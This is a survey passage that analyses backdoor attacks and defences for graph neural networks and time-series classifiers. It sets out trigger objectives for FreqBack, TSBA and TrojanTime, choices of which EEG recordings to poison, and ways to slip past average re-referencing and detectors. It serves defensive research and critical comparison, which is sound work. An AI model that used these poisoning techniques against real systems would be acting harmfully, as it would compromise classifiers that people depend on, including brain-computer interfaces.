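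| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DPGBA, Cora | 0.0% | 12.4% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.0% | 0.0% | 61.5% | 4.0% |

Some of the zeros in the last column are also failures, because a model that gets nearly everything wrong will seldom output the target label. RIGBD left models with a clean accuracy of only 1.9% against the DPGBA attack on Cora and 2.4% against GTA on OGB-arxiv.

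The number of poisoned nodes explains only part of the disagreement. On Cora, Yang and colleagues poisoned 10 nodes and the first two studies poisoned 40, which gave RIGBD more poisoned nodes to detect. But all three studies poisoned 565 nodes in OGB-arxiv, and the ASR under GTA was 0% in two of them and 94.6% in the third.

Step 5 is a likely weak point because it infers the target label from a single node. If a clean node ranks first, RIGBD may choose the wrong label and then train the new model against it. Clean nodes with few neighbours are the most likely to rank first, because their predictions vary the most. Liu and colleagues' detection figures are consistent with this explanation. RIGBD found none of GTA's triggers on Cora. Under DPGBA, it found all the triggers, but 98% of the nodes it flagged were clean.

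### Feature-based homophily

A defence against both kinds of trigger needs a trait that does not depend on edges alone. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* proposes feature-based homophily, the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. A trigger should lower this similarity whether the attacker attaches new neighbours or changes the node itself. Chen and colleagues used almost the same measure to show that injected nodes stand out. The table shows the average cosine similarity in two of the four data sets.

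| Data set and attack | Clean nodes | Poisoned nodes | Trigger nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGB-arxiv, GTA | 0.835 | 0.585 | −0.101 |
| OGB-arxiv, UGBA | 0.835 | 0.710 | 0.800 |
| OGB-arxiv, DPGBA | 0.835 | 0.525 | 0.091 |
| OGB-arxiv, SPEAR | 0.814 | 0.085 | – |
| Flickr, GTA | 0.320 | 0.227 | −0.106 |
| Flickr, UGBA | 0.320 | 0.265 | 0.277 |
| Flickr, DPGBA | 0.320 | 0.272 | −0.103 |
| Flickr, SPEAR | 0.320 | 0.310 | – |

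Poisoned nodes have a lower average than clean ones in every row, and also on Cora and Pubmed, but the size of the gap varies widely. Under SPEAR, it is 0.73 on OGB-arxiv and only 0.01 on Flickr. The number of nodes a threshold would catch depends on how much the values vary around these averages, so a gap of 0.01 would be of little use unless clean nodes hardly varied.

### A theorem that assumes most of its conclusion

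The paper also states a theorem that poisoned nodes have lower feature-based homophily than clean ones, on average, under *any* effective graph backdoor attack. The proof uses a GNN without non-linear functions and measures similarity by the inner product of a node's features and the mean of its neighbours' features. It relies on four premises:

1. Clean nodes have at least the average homophily of the whole graph. If every node is either clean or poisoned, this already implies that poisoned nodes have no more homophily than clean ones, which is nearly the conclusion.
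2. On average, the features that push a poisoned node towards the target class are unlike its neighbours' features. This is plausible when the attacker puts false labels on nodes from other classes. It is doubtful for a clean-label attack, which poisons nodes that already belong to the target class and whose neighbours mostly do too.
3. Any other changes that a feature attack makes do not bring the node closer to its neighbours. The paper's reason is that such changes would not help the attack, so the attacker has no incentive to make them. An attacker who wants to evade this defence does have one.
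4. A subgraph attack lowers the similarity between a poisoned node and its neighbours by some positive margin. For subgraph attacks, this is the effect that the theorem was supposed to establish.

An attacker could exploit the third premise, as a small example shows. Suppose the mean of a node's neighbours' features is (−1, 2), and raising the node's first feature pushes it towards the target class. Adding (1, 0) to the node's features lowers their inner product with the neighbours' mean by 1. Adding (1, 1) gives the same push towards the target class but raises the inner product by 1.

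For feature attacks, the argument mainly shows that poisoned nodes become less similar to their neighbours than they were before. An attacker could offset this drop by choosing to poison nodes that were unusually similar to their neighbours to begin with.

The measurements are therefore better evidence than the theorem. They cover four attacks, none of which was designed to keep feature-based homophily high.

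### CoGBD

The paper's defence, CoGBD, does not set a threshold on homophily directly. It trains a model to reconstruct each node's features $x_i$ and its neighbours' combined features $m_i$, and gives each node an error of

$$e_i = \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2 + a\,\lVert m_i - \hat{m}_i \rVert^2 + b\,\lVert x_i - \hat{m}_i \rVert^2$$

where a hat marks a reconstruction, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. The first term is large when the node itself is unusual, the second when its neighbourhood is unusual, and the third when the two do not match.

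CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. If a flagged node has no label, CoGBD treats it as a possible trigger node and deletes its edges. If it has one, CoGBD treats it as a possible poisoned node and trains the final model away from that label, with more force for more suspicious nodes. (The published formula for this weighting appears to have the wrong sign, because it gives the *least* suspicious nodes the highest scores.)

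The table gives the ASR under SPEAR.

| Data set | No defence | Prune | Outlier detection | RIGBD | CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.3% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 62.3% | 0.0% |
| Pubmed | 92.8% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 7.3% |
| Flickr | 100.0% | 95.9% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| OGB-arxiv | 96.6% | 98.9% | 72.6% | 96.6% | 0.0% |

CoGBD also held GTA, UGBA and DPGBA below 3% on all four data sets. Its clean accuracy was never more than one point below that of the undefended model.

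Surprisingly, CoGBD found every node that SPEAR had poisoned on Flickr, although their homophily was almost the same as that of clean nodes. Some other part of the error must separate them. On OGB-arxiv, removing any one of the three terms left SPEAR's ASR below 1%, so the third term, which represents homophily, was not essential there either. Without that term, however, DPGBA's ASR rose from 0.1% to 79.3%.

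CoGBD flags 3% of the roughly 135,000 training nodes in OGB-arxiv, or about 4,000. SPEAR poisoned only 565 nodes, so at least six in seven of those flagged are clean. These false positives do little harm to the final model, but the list would be a poor basis for accusing anyone of tampering.

The paper does not test CoGBD against an attack designed to evade it. This is a serious omission, because similarity filters against false edges also looked strong until Mujkanovic and colleagues designed attacks for each one.

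### Too similar or too different?

Liu and colleagues base their defence, SimGuard, on the finding that trigger nodes are too similar to each other, wherever they are in the graph. This doesn't contradict *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, which finds that trigger nodes are too different from their own neighbours.

Trigger nodes can easily be too similar to each other and too different from the nodes they are attached to. Suppose an attacker attaches a trigger node with features (−1, −1) to a node with features (1, 0), and an identical trigger node to a distant node with features (0, 1). The two trigger nodes have a cosine similarity of 1 with each other and −0.71 with the nodes they are attached to.

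GTA produces this pattern. On Cora, Liu and colleagues found that almost all of its trigger nodes had practically the same features, as did DPGBA's. Both attacks use a generator that is supposed to fit the trigger to each node, but the generator seems to find one trigger that works almost everywhere and repeat it.

UGBA's triggers resemble the nodes they are attached to more closely and vary more, but they are still more like one another than clean nodes are. Unlike clean nodes, they also resemble clean nodes far away in the graph. The attack makes each trigger fit its neighbourhood but does not reproduce the variety of the whole graph.

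SimGuard first groups nodes with nearly identical features and treats a group as triggers if all its members also have the same number of edges. To catch less uniform triggers such as UGBA's, it also measures each node's distance from a sample of nodes that are probably clean and looks for a large gap in the sorted distances. It then trains a detector on these triggers. The detector also removes trigger nodes at test time, whereas RIGBD leaves them in place and tries to make the model ignore them.

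This difference affects what happens to the attacked nodes. Training a model not to give a node the target label does not tell it which other label is right. Liu and colleagues estimate the share of attacked nodes that would return to their original prediction as

$$\frac{1-\rho}{K-1}$$

where $K$ is now the number of classes and $\rho$ is the share of nodes that the model put in the target class before the attack. The formula assumes that the trigger drowns out everything else about the node and that the new prediction is equally likely to be any of the other classes. With seven equally common classes, as a rough model of Cora, it gives 14%. When Liu and colleagues told RIGBD exactly which nodes were poisoned, 16% of the nodes attacked with GTA recovered and the ASR was zero. With SimGuard, all of them recovered. A low ASR can therefore hide the fact that most attacked nodes still get a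 wrong label.

SimGuard kept the ASR below 10% in 23 of 24 combinations of attack and data set. The exception was DPGBA on Flickr, where the ASR was 86% even though nearly all the nodes had returned to their original predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute the high ASR to the model putting many Flickr nodes in the target class even without an attack.

The SimGuard paper also tests the defence against an attack modified to evade it, which is penalised for making its triggers alike. SimGuard kept the attack success rate below 6% in eight of nine settings, but the rate was still 81.8% in the other, on Cora. The reason is unclear, because the detector found 97% of the triggers in that test.

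SimGuard covers only attacks that attach trigger nodes. Against SPEAR, it would have no trigger nodes to compare.

### Internal correlation and external influence

Yang and colleagues argue that a trigger can change a node's prediction only if it influences that node enough through message passing. An attacker can achieve this with a few trigger nodes that each have a strong effect, or with several that form a pattern the model can easily memorise. To leave attackers no good option, PRAETORIAN, the defence Yang and colleagues published in May 2026, looks for both.

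PRAETORIAN measures a node's external influence by hiding its features and recording how much the predictions for its neighbours change. It measures internal correlation by hiding a node's features and using an autoencoder to reconstruct them from the surrounding nodes. A node whose features are easy to reconstruct gets a high score.

Outlier detection and CoGBD instead flag nodes that are hard to reconstruct. Easy and hard reconstruction can both indicate a trigger, because triggers can be unlike ordinary nodes and also very repetitive. If an attacker inserts hundreds of near-copies of the same trigger, an autoencoder can learn to reproduce it. Liu and colleagues warn about this effect and remove suspiciously similar nodes before they train their own autoencoder. This effect may also explain why CoGBD found 69.6% of DPGBA's trigger nodes on OGB-arxiv when each trigger had three nodes, but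 fewer than 20% when each had four or five.

PRAETORIAN combines the two scores and passes them along the edges to labelled nodes, so that a suspicious trigger also raises the score of the node it is attached to. It then looks for a gap between a large group of low scores and a small group of high ones. If there is a clear gap, it excludes the suspected poisoned nodes and trigger nodes from ordinary training and trains the model not to give them the target label. If there isn't, it flags nothing, unlike CoGBD, which always flags a fixed share.

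Across four subgraph attacks and four data sets, the average ASR fell from 85.0% to 0.55%. Clean accuracy averaged 68.8%, against 69.5% for models trained on clean graphs. The tests support using both scores. On OGB-arxiv, using only internal correlation left GTA's ASR at 96%, while using only external influence left UGBA's at 99% and DPGBA's at 93%. Simply removing the detected nodes and retraining left an average ASR of 66%, and Zhang and colleagues had found much the same with RIGBD.

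Yang and colleagues also designed attacks against PRAETORIAN. One uses a single trigger node, so the trigger has no internal pattern, and poisons only nodes already in the target class, which makes the trigger's influence harder to see. With 10 poisoned nodes on Cora, the defence found only 28% of them and reduced the ASR from 53.7% to 18.1%, the highest among the variants of this attack. Poisoning more nodes made the attack easier to detect.

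Another attack adds random noise to the triggers and spreads the backdoor over more nodes. Its ASR exceeded 80% only with at least 80 poisoned nodes or very large triggers, and clean accuracy then fell by more than 10 points. An owner would probably notice a loss of that size.

The main tests do not include SPEAR. A feature trigger has no separate trigger nodes, so the argument about how many nodes the attacker uses does not directly apply. The poisoned node might still have an unusual influence on its neighbours, but that would need testing.

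### Repairing a model with a little clean data

An owner who downloads a trained model may never see its training data. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* considers this case for models that classify whole graphs, where the owner has a possibly backdoored model and a small set of clean graphs.

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which continues training the model on the clean graphs. Another repair, distillation, uses the fine-tuned copy as a teacher and trains the backdoored model to imitate the teacher's internal representations. The table gives the ASR of GTA on PROTEINS, a collection of protein graphs, after each repair. It averaged 93.9% before repair. The graph attention network and GIN are two alternatives to the GCN.

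| Model | Fine-tuning, 5% clean data | Fine-tuning, 20% | Distillation, 5% | Distillation, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 84.4% | 63.4% | 72.5% | 59.2% |
| Graph attention network | 86.0% | 38.9% | 79.5% | 23.5% |
| GIN | 42.5% | 22.9% | 41.1% | 21.0% |

Fine-tuning needs 20% clean data, and distillation 15%, to bring the ASR below 25% on GIN. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* summarises these results without limiting them to GIN, but the ASR on a GCN stayed above 59% with either method even with 20% clean data. This is probably because clean graphs never activate the backdoor, so training on them does little to remove it.

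The paper's own method, GraphNAD, changes what the backdoored model imitates by training it to match the teacher's attention maps and the relations between them from layer to layer. Each map summarises a layer's representations by showing where the layer responds most strongly. With 3% clean data, the paper reports an ASR below 5% and an accuracy loss of at most 5%. It reports an ASR below 10% with public data from a different source. These results are striking because the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model, and the table suggests that such a copy keeps much of its backdoor when clean data are scarce.

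### What can be proved

All these defences could fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. A certificate instead proves that no attack within a stated budget can change a particular prediction.

Randomised smoothing does this by voting. The owner makes many copies of the graph, deletes each edge in each copy with probability $\beta$, and takes the most common prediction. If an attacker adds $k$ edges, all of them are deleted in a share $\beta^k$ of the copies, which then look as they would have without the attack. The original class wins if the model predicts it for all of these copies and $\beta^k > 1/2$, even if the prediction for every other copy is the target label. This guarantee covers up to six added edges at $\beta = 0.9$ but none at $\beta = 0.5$. The owner can only sample a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

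This argument also works for a backdoored model, because the model is held fixed and the only question is whether adding the trigger can change the vote. The original prediction could still be wrong. Deleting 90% of the edges also leaves the model little of the graph to learn from.

*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* tested smoothing with $\beta = 0.5$, where the calculation above gives no guarantee. On OGB-arxiv, smoothing lowered the ASR of the three subgraph attacks from more than 92% to between 27% and 47%, but also reduced clean accuracy by three to five points. SPEAR's ASR was still 83%, since deleting edges does not remove a feature trigger.

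Zhang, Jia and colleagues had already tried a form of randomised smoothing against their random-subgraph attack on graph classification, and it worked in some cases but not others. Their triggers far exceed the budget in the example above. The trigger for the Twitter data has 13 nodes, so inserting it can change up to 78 links.

Certifying a model against poisoning is harder. The owner has to show that no allowed change to the training data would alter the prediction after retraining, which means solving the two-level problem that Metattack only approximates. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) gave the first certificates of this kind for GNNs. The method uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks learn, to replace the training process with a set of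 equations and inequalities. A solver then searches for a poisoned data set that satisfies them and changes the prediction. If the solver proves that none exists, the prediction is certified.

The budget in this certificate consists of the set of nodes the attacker controls and the largest change allowed to each node's features. The edges and labels stay fixed. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, a follow-up by Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2025), covers false labels instead. Its budget is the number of training labels the attacker can change.

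Neither certificate covers GTA, UGBA or DPGBA, which add nodes and edges, or SPEAR, which changes features and labels together. The certificates come closest to covering clean-label feature attacks such as CGBA, but only if the feature changes are small enough. Exact certificates are also limited to small training sets because the calculations become much harder as the number of labelled nodes grows.

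## Triggers in time-series classification

A temporal trigger is a waveform that the attacker either writes over part of a series or adds to it. The readings in a time series have a fixed order, unlike the nodes of a graph. The attacker can therefore put the trigger at the same time steps in every recording, much like putting a bright pixel in the same corner of every image.

Suppose a recording has the values 2, 3, 5, 4, 2, 1. An attacker could replace the first two values with 5 and 1, giving 5, 1, 5, 4, 2, 1. This trigger is identical in every recording, but it destroys the original values and may leave a visible jump. Adding a small zigzag of +0.2 and −0.2 instead gives 2.2, 2.8, 5.2, 3.8, 2.2, 0.8. This keeps the shape of the curve, but the model has to learn to distinguish the zigzag from the signal underneath.

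A fixed trigger uses the same waveform for every recording, while an input-specific trigger varies with the recording. As with graphs, this variation leaves defenders no shared pattern to look for, but the attacker needs a program to compute the trigger and must have the recording before running it.

*Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes an early attack that converts heartbeat recordings into images, either by plotting the curve or by arranging the readings in a square grid, and then targets an image classifier. Later attacks work directly on the time series.

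### TimeTrojan: searching for a waveform

*Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification* (2022) introduced TimeTrojan, which searches for a trigger that meets several goals at once. In *BadTime*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that first uses the model's gradients to find the time steps that most affect the target class's score, then tunes the trigger with an evolutionary algorithm that combines candidates and keeps those that work best.

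The TimeTrojan paper tested six classifiers on six data sets and reported an ASR of 100% in most cases, with no effect on clean accuracy. In *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024) later used two versions of TimeTrojan to poison 10% of the training data in three data sets. The ASR was again high, between 76% and 98%, but clean accuracy fell by 11 to 17 points.

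In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found smaller losses of 4 points on Epilepsy (accelerometer recordings of four activities) and 8.5 points on RacketSports (smartwatch recordings of racket strokes). Three of the five researchers had also worked on TimeTrojan, so they had no obvious reason to make it look worse than it is.

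TimeTrojan is also slow. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it took 34 hours to generate triggers for 352 recordings of hand gestures. Two other attacks, TSBA and FreqBack, each took less than 30 seconds.

### TSBA: a generator for each series

TSBA is the attack that Jiang and colleagues proposed in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*. It trains a generator, a small neural network that takes a series and outputs a trigger of the same length, in four steps:

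1. Train a classifier on clean data for 20 epochs (passes through the data).
2. Train the generator to produce triggers that make this classifier output the target label. No value may change by more than 10% of the series' range.
3. Add the new triggers to 10% of the training series, give these series the target label, and train the classifier on the clean and poisoned data together.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, so that the generator and the classifier adapt to each other.

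Jiang and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker. In TSBA-A, the attacker controls training and gives the victim the finished classifier. In TSBA-B, which is data poisoning in the strict sense, the attacker only poisons the data, and the victim trains a new classifier on it.

The experiments compared TSBA with three simple triggers. Two overwrite 5% of the time steps with spikes that alternate between the series' highest and lowest values. The third adds noise like the power-line hum in heart recordings. The table gives averages over 13 data sets and three models.

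| Trigger | ASR |
|---|---|
| Spikes at the start of the series | 52% |
| Spikes over peaks or troughs | 54% |
| Power-line noise across the whole series | 74% |
| TSBA-B | 82% |
| TSBA-A | 99% |

The figures for the simple triggers overstate how well they work. Eight of the 13 data sets have only two classes. By Jiang and colleagues' method of calculating ASR, an accurate model unaffected by the trigger has an ASR of 50% if both classes are equally common. The spikes therefore probably did little on those data sets. They had some effect on UWave, a set of gestures with eight classes, where the spikes at the start had an average ASR of 44%.

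TSBA-A lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points and TSBA-B by about 5. The average trigger size was 2.1% of the series' range. Jiang and colleagues describe their method as a generative adversarial network, but the published procedure lacks the second network that normally learns to tell real samples from generated ones, so only the 10% limit keeps the triggers inconspicuous.

They also trained a universal generator on ten other data sets and used it to poison all 13 data sets in the study. Its ASR was less than 4 points below that of TSBA-B, so an attacker may not need a new generator for each kind of data.

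### FreqBack: aiming at sensitive frequencies

FreqBack, the attack that Huang and colleagues propose, designs the trigger as a mixture of waves. A Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of waves, from slow ones that complete one cycle over the whole recording to fast ones that change direction at almost every step. FreqBack estimates which of these waves the model reacts to and concentrates the trigger there:

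1. Use the Fourier transform to build a pure wave $U_t$ for each frequency $t$.
2. Add each wave to the clean series and measure how much the model's loss rises. The sensitivity to frequency $t$ is

$$S_t = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(X,y)\in D}\Big[\ell\big(f(X+\lambda U_t),\,y\big)-\ell\big(f(X),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the data set, $f$ is the model, $\ell$ is the loss and $\lambda$ sets the size of the disturbance.

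3. For each series, find the trigger $p$, written as a list of wave strengths, that minimises

$$\ell\big(f(X+\mathcal{F}^{-1}(p)),\,\tilde y\big)+\alpha\,\lVert S-p\rVert^2+\beta\big(\lVert p\rVert^2+\lVert\mathcal{F}^{-1}(p)\rVert^2\big)$$

Here $\tilde y$ is the target label and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the wave strengths back into a waveform. The first term makes the model output the target label, the second makes the trigger strong at sensitive frequencies, and the third keeps it small. With several channels, the attacker measures $S$ for each one and averages the second term over the channels.

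4. Fine-tune the model on clean and triggered series, then return to step 2 with the new model. The experiments used three rounds.

For example, suppose the average loss is 0.4 on clean series, 1.9 after adding a slow wave and 0.5 after adding a fast one. The sensitivities are then 1.5 and 0.1, so the second term favours a trigger made mostly of the slow wave. This trigger adds new waves to the series, whereas a phase trigger shifts the waves that are already there.

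Recurrent networks, which read a series step by step and carry a memory forward, were more sensitive to low frequencies. Convolutional networks, which scan short stretches of the series, were more sensitive to middle and high frequencies, as was a model that combines convolution with attention. A plausible explanation is that a convolutional network's short filters respond to rapid local changes, while a recurrent network's memory builds up slow trends.

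Huang and colleagues tested FreqBack on five models and eight data sets, and the average ASR was above 90% on every data set. They report a loss of less than 3% in clean accuracy. The average loss was about one point, but it reached 3.3 points on a set of stock prices where even clean models were right only 40% of the time.

It is less clear that matching the model's frequencies explains this success. When Huang and colleagues removed the second term from step 3, the ASR was still between 88% and 100% on the seven data sets they tried. Putting the term back raised the ASR by at most 2.9 points and lowered it slightly on three data sets. Restricting the trigger to either low or high frequencies changed the ASR by at most 4 points. Most of the success therefore seems to come from fitting a trigger to each series.

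As with GTA and CGBA on graphs, part of that success may come from evasion, because the attacker fits each test trigger to the trained model.

### Why TSBA scores 99% in one paper and 12% in another

Huang and colleagues also tested TSBA and found an average ASR below 50% on seven of their eight data sets. Both papers use the UWave and ElectricDevices data sets (the latter records the electricity use of household devices), and the table gives TSBA's average ASR on each.

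| Data set | Original paper, TSBA-A | Original paper, TSBA-B | Huang and colleagues, one target label | Huang and colleagues, random target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElectricDevices | 99.7% | 82.0% | 98.6% | 14.4% |
| UWave | 97.8% | 72.9% | 99.0% | 11.8% |

The low figures come from a test in which each series gets its own target label, chosen at random from the wrong labels. The original paper uses the first class of the data set as the target label for every triggered series. When Huang and colleagues also used a single target label, they reproduced the original result for an attacker who controls training.

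Random targets are a problem for TSBA because its generator receives only the series. Suppose a series belongs to class A and the attacker's target is equally likely to be B or C. The generator produces the same trigger in both cases, so the model gives the same answer and can match the target at most half the time. With $K$ classes, the expected ASR on new series cannot exceed $1/(K-1)$, however good the trigger is. The results for all eight data sets fit this limit:

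| Data set | Classes | Limit for TSBA with random targets | TSBA, random targets | TSBA, one target | FreqBack, random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 2 | 100% | 78.5% | 90.3% | 99.0% |
| Synthetic | 3 | 50% | 41.8% | 99.5% | 95.5% |
| Climate | 3 | 50% | 46.3% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Stock | 3 | 50% | 34.5% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Epilepsy | 4 | 33.3% | 22.9% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| RacketSports | 4 | 33.3% | 20.7% | 95.1% | 93.1% |
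| ElectricDevices | 7 | 16.7% | 14.4% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| UWave | 8 | 14.3% | 11.8% | 99.0% | 91.1% |

This also explains why Eye, a set of brain recordings, is the exception. Eye has only two classes, so each series has only one possible wrong label. A generator that can identify the class of a series can therefore also determine its target label.

FreqBack has no such limit because the formula in step 3 includes the target label. This is an advantage for an attacker who wants to choose a different label each time. But the test uses TSBA for a task it was not designed for, and giving its generator the target label as a second input might remove most of the gap.

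Huang and colleagues attribute TSBA's low scores to the generator's limited information about the target, but earlier in the paper they use the same scores as evidence that existing triggers disturb the wrong frequencies. The scores cannot support that claim, because TSBA reaches 90% to 100% with a single target label.

Both papers used an LSTM, a common recurrent network, and a TCN, a convolutional one, so the choice of model does not explain the difference. On UWave with random targets, Huang and colleagues found an ASR of 10.2% for the LSTM and 12.5% for the TCN. With one target, the ASR was 100% for the LSTM and 98.8% for the TCN.

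Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls training, as in TSBA-A, and use 50% backdoor data for every attack. They call this an ideal scenario for the attacker. The original TSBA paper used 10%. The higher proportion may have raised TSBA's attack success rate and reduced its clean accuracy, which fell by 14.5 points on Epilepsy even with one target label. FreqBack's clean accuracy fell by less than a point under the same conditions.

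The results for an attacker who can only poison data are less certain. In the original paper, TSBA-B had an ASR of 76.7% on UWave with a ResNet, a type of convolutional network. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the attack in 2024, again with a ResNet and 10% poisoned data, the ASR was 94.1%. It was also 12 points higher than in the original paper on a set of heart recordings and 19 points higher on a set of spoken digits. The same team obtained both sets of results, so an attack's ASR can differ between close repetitions by more than the gap between two competing attacks.

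### TrojanTime: no access to the training data

*TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes an attack for someone who can alter a stored model but doesn't know what data it was trained on. Like GTA on graphs, the attack changes the model's weights directly instead of poisoning the victim's data.

The attacker starts with an unrelated data set and resizes its series to fit the model. The model may classify all these series alike, so the attacker makes a copy of each one for every class and alters the copy until the model assigns it to that class. The altered copies form a substitute data set that covers all the classes. The attacker also records the model's original output scores for each altered copy.

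The attacker then adds a trigger to a copy of every altered series and continues training the model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert f'(x)-f(x)\rVert^2 + \ell\big(f'(T(x)),\,k\big)$$

where $f$ is the original model, $f'$ is the altered one, $T(x)$ is the series $x$ with the trigger and $k$ is the target label. The first term preserves the original scores on series without a trigger, and the second teaches the backdoor. The attacker also freezes the model's batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using averages from the original training data. Otherwise these averages would drift towards the substitute data.

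Each part of the attack helps in some cases. With one network on ECG5000, a heartbeat data set, the full attack reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 93.9%. The ASR fell to 19.6% without frozen layers and to 43.2% without the step that covers all the classes. On another data set, removing the first term of the loss lowered clean accuracy from 95% to 65%.

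Dong and colleagues tested four networks on eight data sets. They used the same kinds of simple trigger as the TSBA paper. Before the attack, the models' clean accuracy averaged 81.8%.

| Trigger | ASR | Clean accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added sine wave (three wavelengths) | 66–67% | 64–67% |
| Fixed pattern that replaces part of the series | 86.3% | 73.9% |
| Random pattern that replaces part of the series | 90.3% | 67.0% |

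Dong and colleagues found that replacing part of the series worked better than adding a pattern to it, the opposite of what Jiang and colleagues found with spikes and power-line noise. Dong and colleagues suggest that replacement changes the series' frequencies more than adding a weak sine wave does. But the two teams implanted the backdoor in very different ways, and their results together give no general reason to prefer either kind of trigger.

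The averages also include models that the attack seems to have broken. On the TwoPatterns data set, one network's clean accuracy fell from 100% to 25.9% with each of the five triggers, while its ASR was always 100%. The model probably now puts every series in the target class, with or without a trigger, in which case the 100% ASR is not evidence of a backdoor.

Clean accuracy does not always reveal such a failure. On Earthquakes, a set of sensor recordings, 13 of the 20 combinations of network and trigger had a clean accuracy of exactly 74.8% and an ASR of 100%. Identical scores from different networks suggest that they all put every series in the same class, which makes up 74.8% of the test set. This would look like a nearly perfect backdoor because the original models scored between 71% and 77%. Measuring how often a model outputs the target label on clean series would show whether it always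 predicts that label.

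## Phase triggers

Researchers use "phase" for three things in attacks on time series. For a repeated pulse, the phase is the point in each cycle when the pulse starts. For a radio signal, it is the angle of each transmitted symbol. For a Fourier transform, it is the angle of each frequency component, which determines how the waves in a series line up. Attacks that rotate a radio signal or shift the waves in a voice recording use the phase itself as the trigger. In the attack on brain recordings, the trigger is the pulse, and the attacker varies its phase so that the model learns to ignore the timing.

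### A pulse that works at any moment

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A brain-computer interface classifies these recordings, for instance to let a disabled person control a wheelchair. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, used a "narrow period pulse" as the trigger:

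$$N(t) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } nT+\phi \le t < nT+\phi+dT \text{ for some whole number } n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the amplitude, $T$ the period and $\phi$ the phase. The duty cycle $d$ is the share of each period during which the pulse is on. With a period of 0.2 seconds and a duty cycle of 10%, the pulse lasts 20 milliseconds and repeats five times a second. The attacker adds this signal to some training recordings and gives those recordings the target label.

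The classifier receives a slice of one to two seconds, and an attacker who interferes with the electrodes does not know when the slice begins, so the attacker cannot control where the trigger falls within it. For example, in a slice of ten readings, a pulse that lasts one reading and repeats every five is 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 with a phase of 0, and 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 with a phase of 2. A model trained only on the first version could learn to check only the first and sixth readings, and would then miss the second version.

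The attacker therefore draws a new random phase, between 0 and $0.8T$, for every poisoned recording. The repeating pulse is then the only thing the poisoned recordings have in common, so the model has to learn to recognise it wherever it starts. With random phases, poisoning 1% of the data gave an average ASR of 80% on one of three tasks, and poisoning 6% gave 60% on the other two.

The next table shows the results for the strongest pulse in a simpler test, where the pulse had the same phase in training and testing. Unlike many graph attack papers, this one also tests a clean model on the same triggers, so readers can separate the effect of the backdoor from evasion.

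| Task | Model | Clean model given pulses | Backdoored model given pulses (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction to an error | EEGNet | 8.9% | 90.8% |
| Reaction to an error | DeepCNN | 28.3% | 98.7% |
| Imagined movement | EEGNet | 5.0% | 86.6% |
| Imagined movement | DeepCNN | 4.2% | 81.4% |
| Imagined movement | CSP with logistic regression | 0.7% | 37.5% |
| Reaction to a target image | EEGNet | 0.7% | 98.4% |

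EEGNet and DeepCNN are convolutional networks. CSP is an older method that looks for combinations of channels that differ between the classes.

Meng and colleagues report that poisoned recordings look like normal ones. This is more plausible for the target-image data, where the strongest pulse was 1% of the signal's standard deviation, than for the imagined-movement data, where it was 150%. However, the faintest pulse on the target-image data lowered the clean accuracy of one older method from 63.8% to 48.0%, perhaps because the model could not distinguish poisoned recordings from clean ones and learned the false labels.

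A routine processing step can also delete the trigger. Many laboratories subtract the average of all channels from each channel (average re-referencing), which removes a pulse that is identical in every channel. An attacker can avoid this by adding the pulse to only some channels. Using a random tenth of the channels raised the ASR against CSP from about 25% to 87%, which is consistent with CSP's reliance on differences between channels.

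Meng and colleagues added the pulses in software, and left both the hardware and possible defences to future work.

### Choosing which recordings to poison

People's brain signals differ, so developers often train an interface on recordings from earlier users and then adapt it to a new one. *Active Poisoning* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who publishes poisoned recordings for others to train on. The trigger is again a pulse with a random phase, now with a one-second period and a 20% duty cycle.

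Their main addition is a way of choosing which recordings to poison. The attacker trains a model and picks recordings that the model confidently assigns to the non-target class, preferring those unlike the rest. The reasoning is that a trigger strong enough to override clear evidence will also override weak evidence. SPEAR, the feature attack on graphs, instead poisons nodes whose class is uncertain.

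The table gives the ASR averaged over four data sets, with 5% of the recordings poisoned. The ASR counts only recordings that the model classified correctly without the trigger. The last two columns show the ASR after the victim fine-tuned the whole model on a labelled 20% of the new user's data.

| Model | Random choice | Confident and varied | Random choice, after fine-tuning | Confident and varied, after fine-tuning |
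|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 82.8% | 92.7% | 47.7% | 68.7% |
| DeepCNN | 68.1% | 88.9% | 18.1% | 43.7% |
| ShallowCNN | 27.0% | 62.3% | 4.7% | 37.2% |

Careful selection mattered most for ShallowCNN, which has only one convolutional block. It also made the backdoor harder to remove and worked when the attacker's model differed from the victim's.

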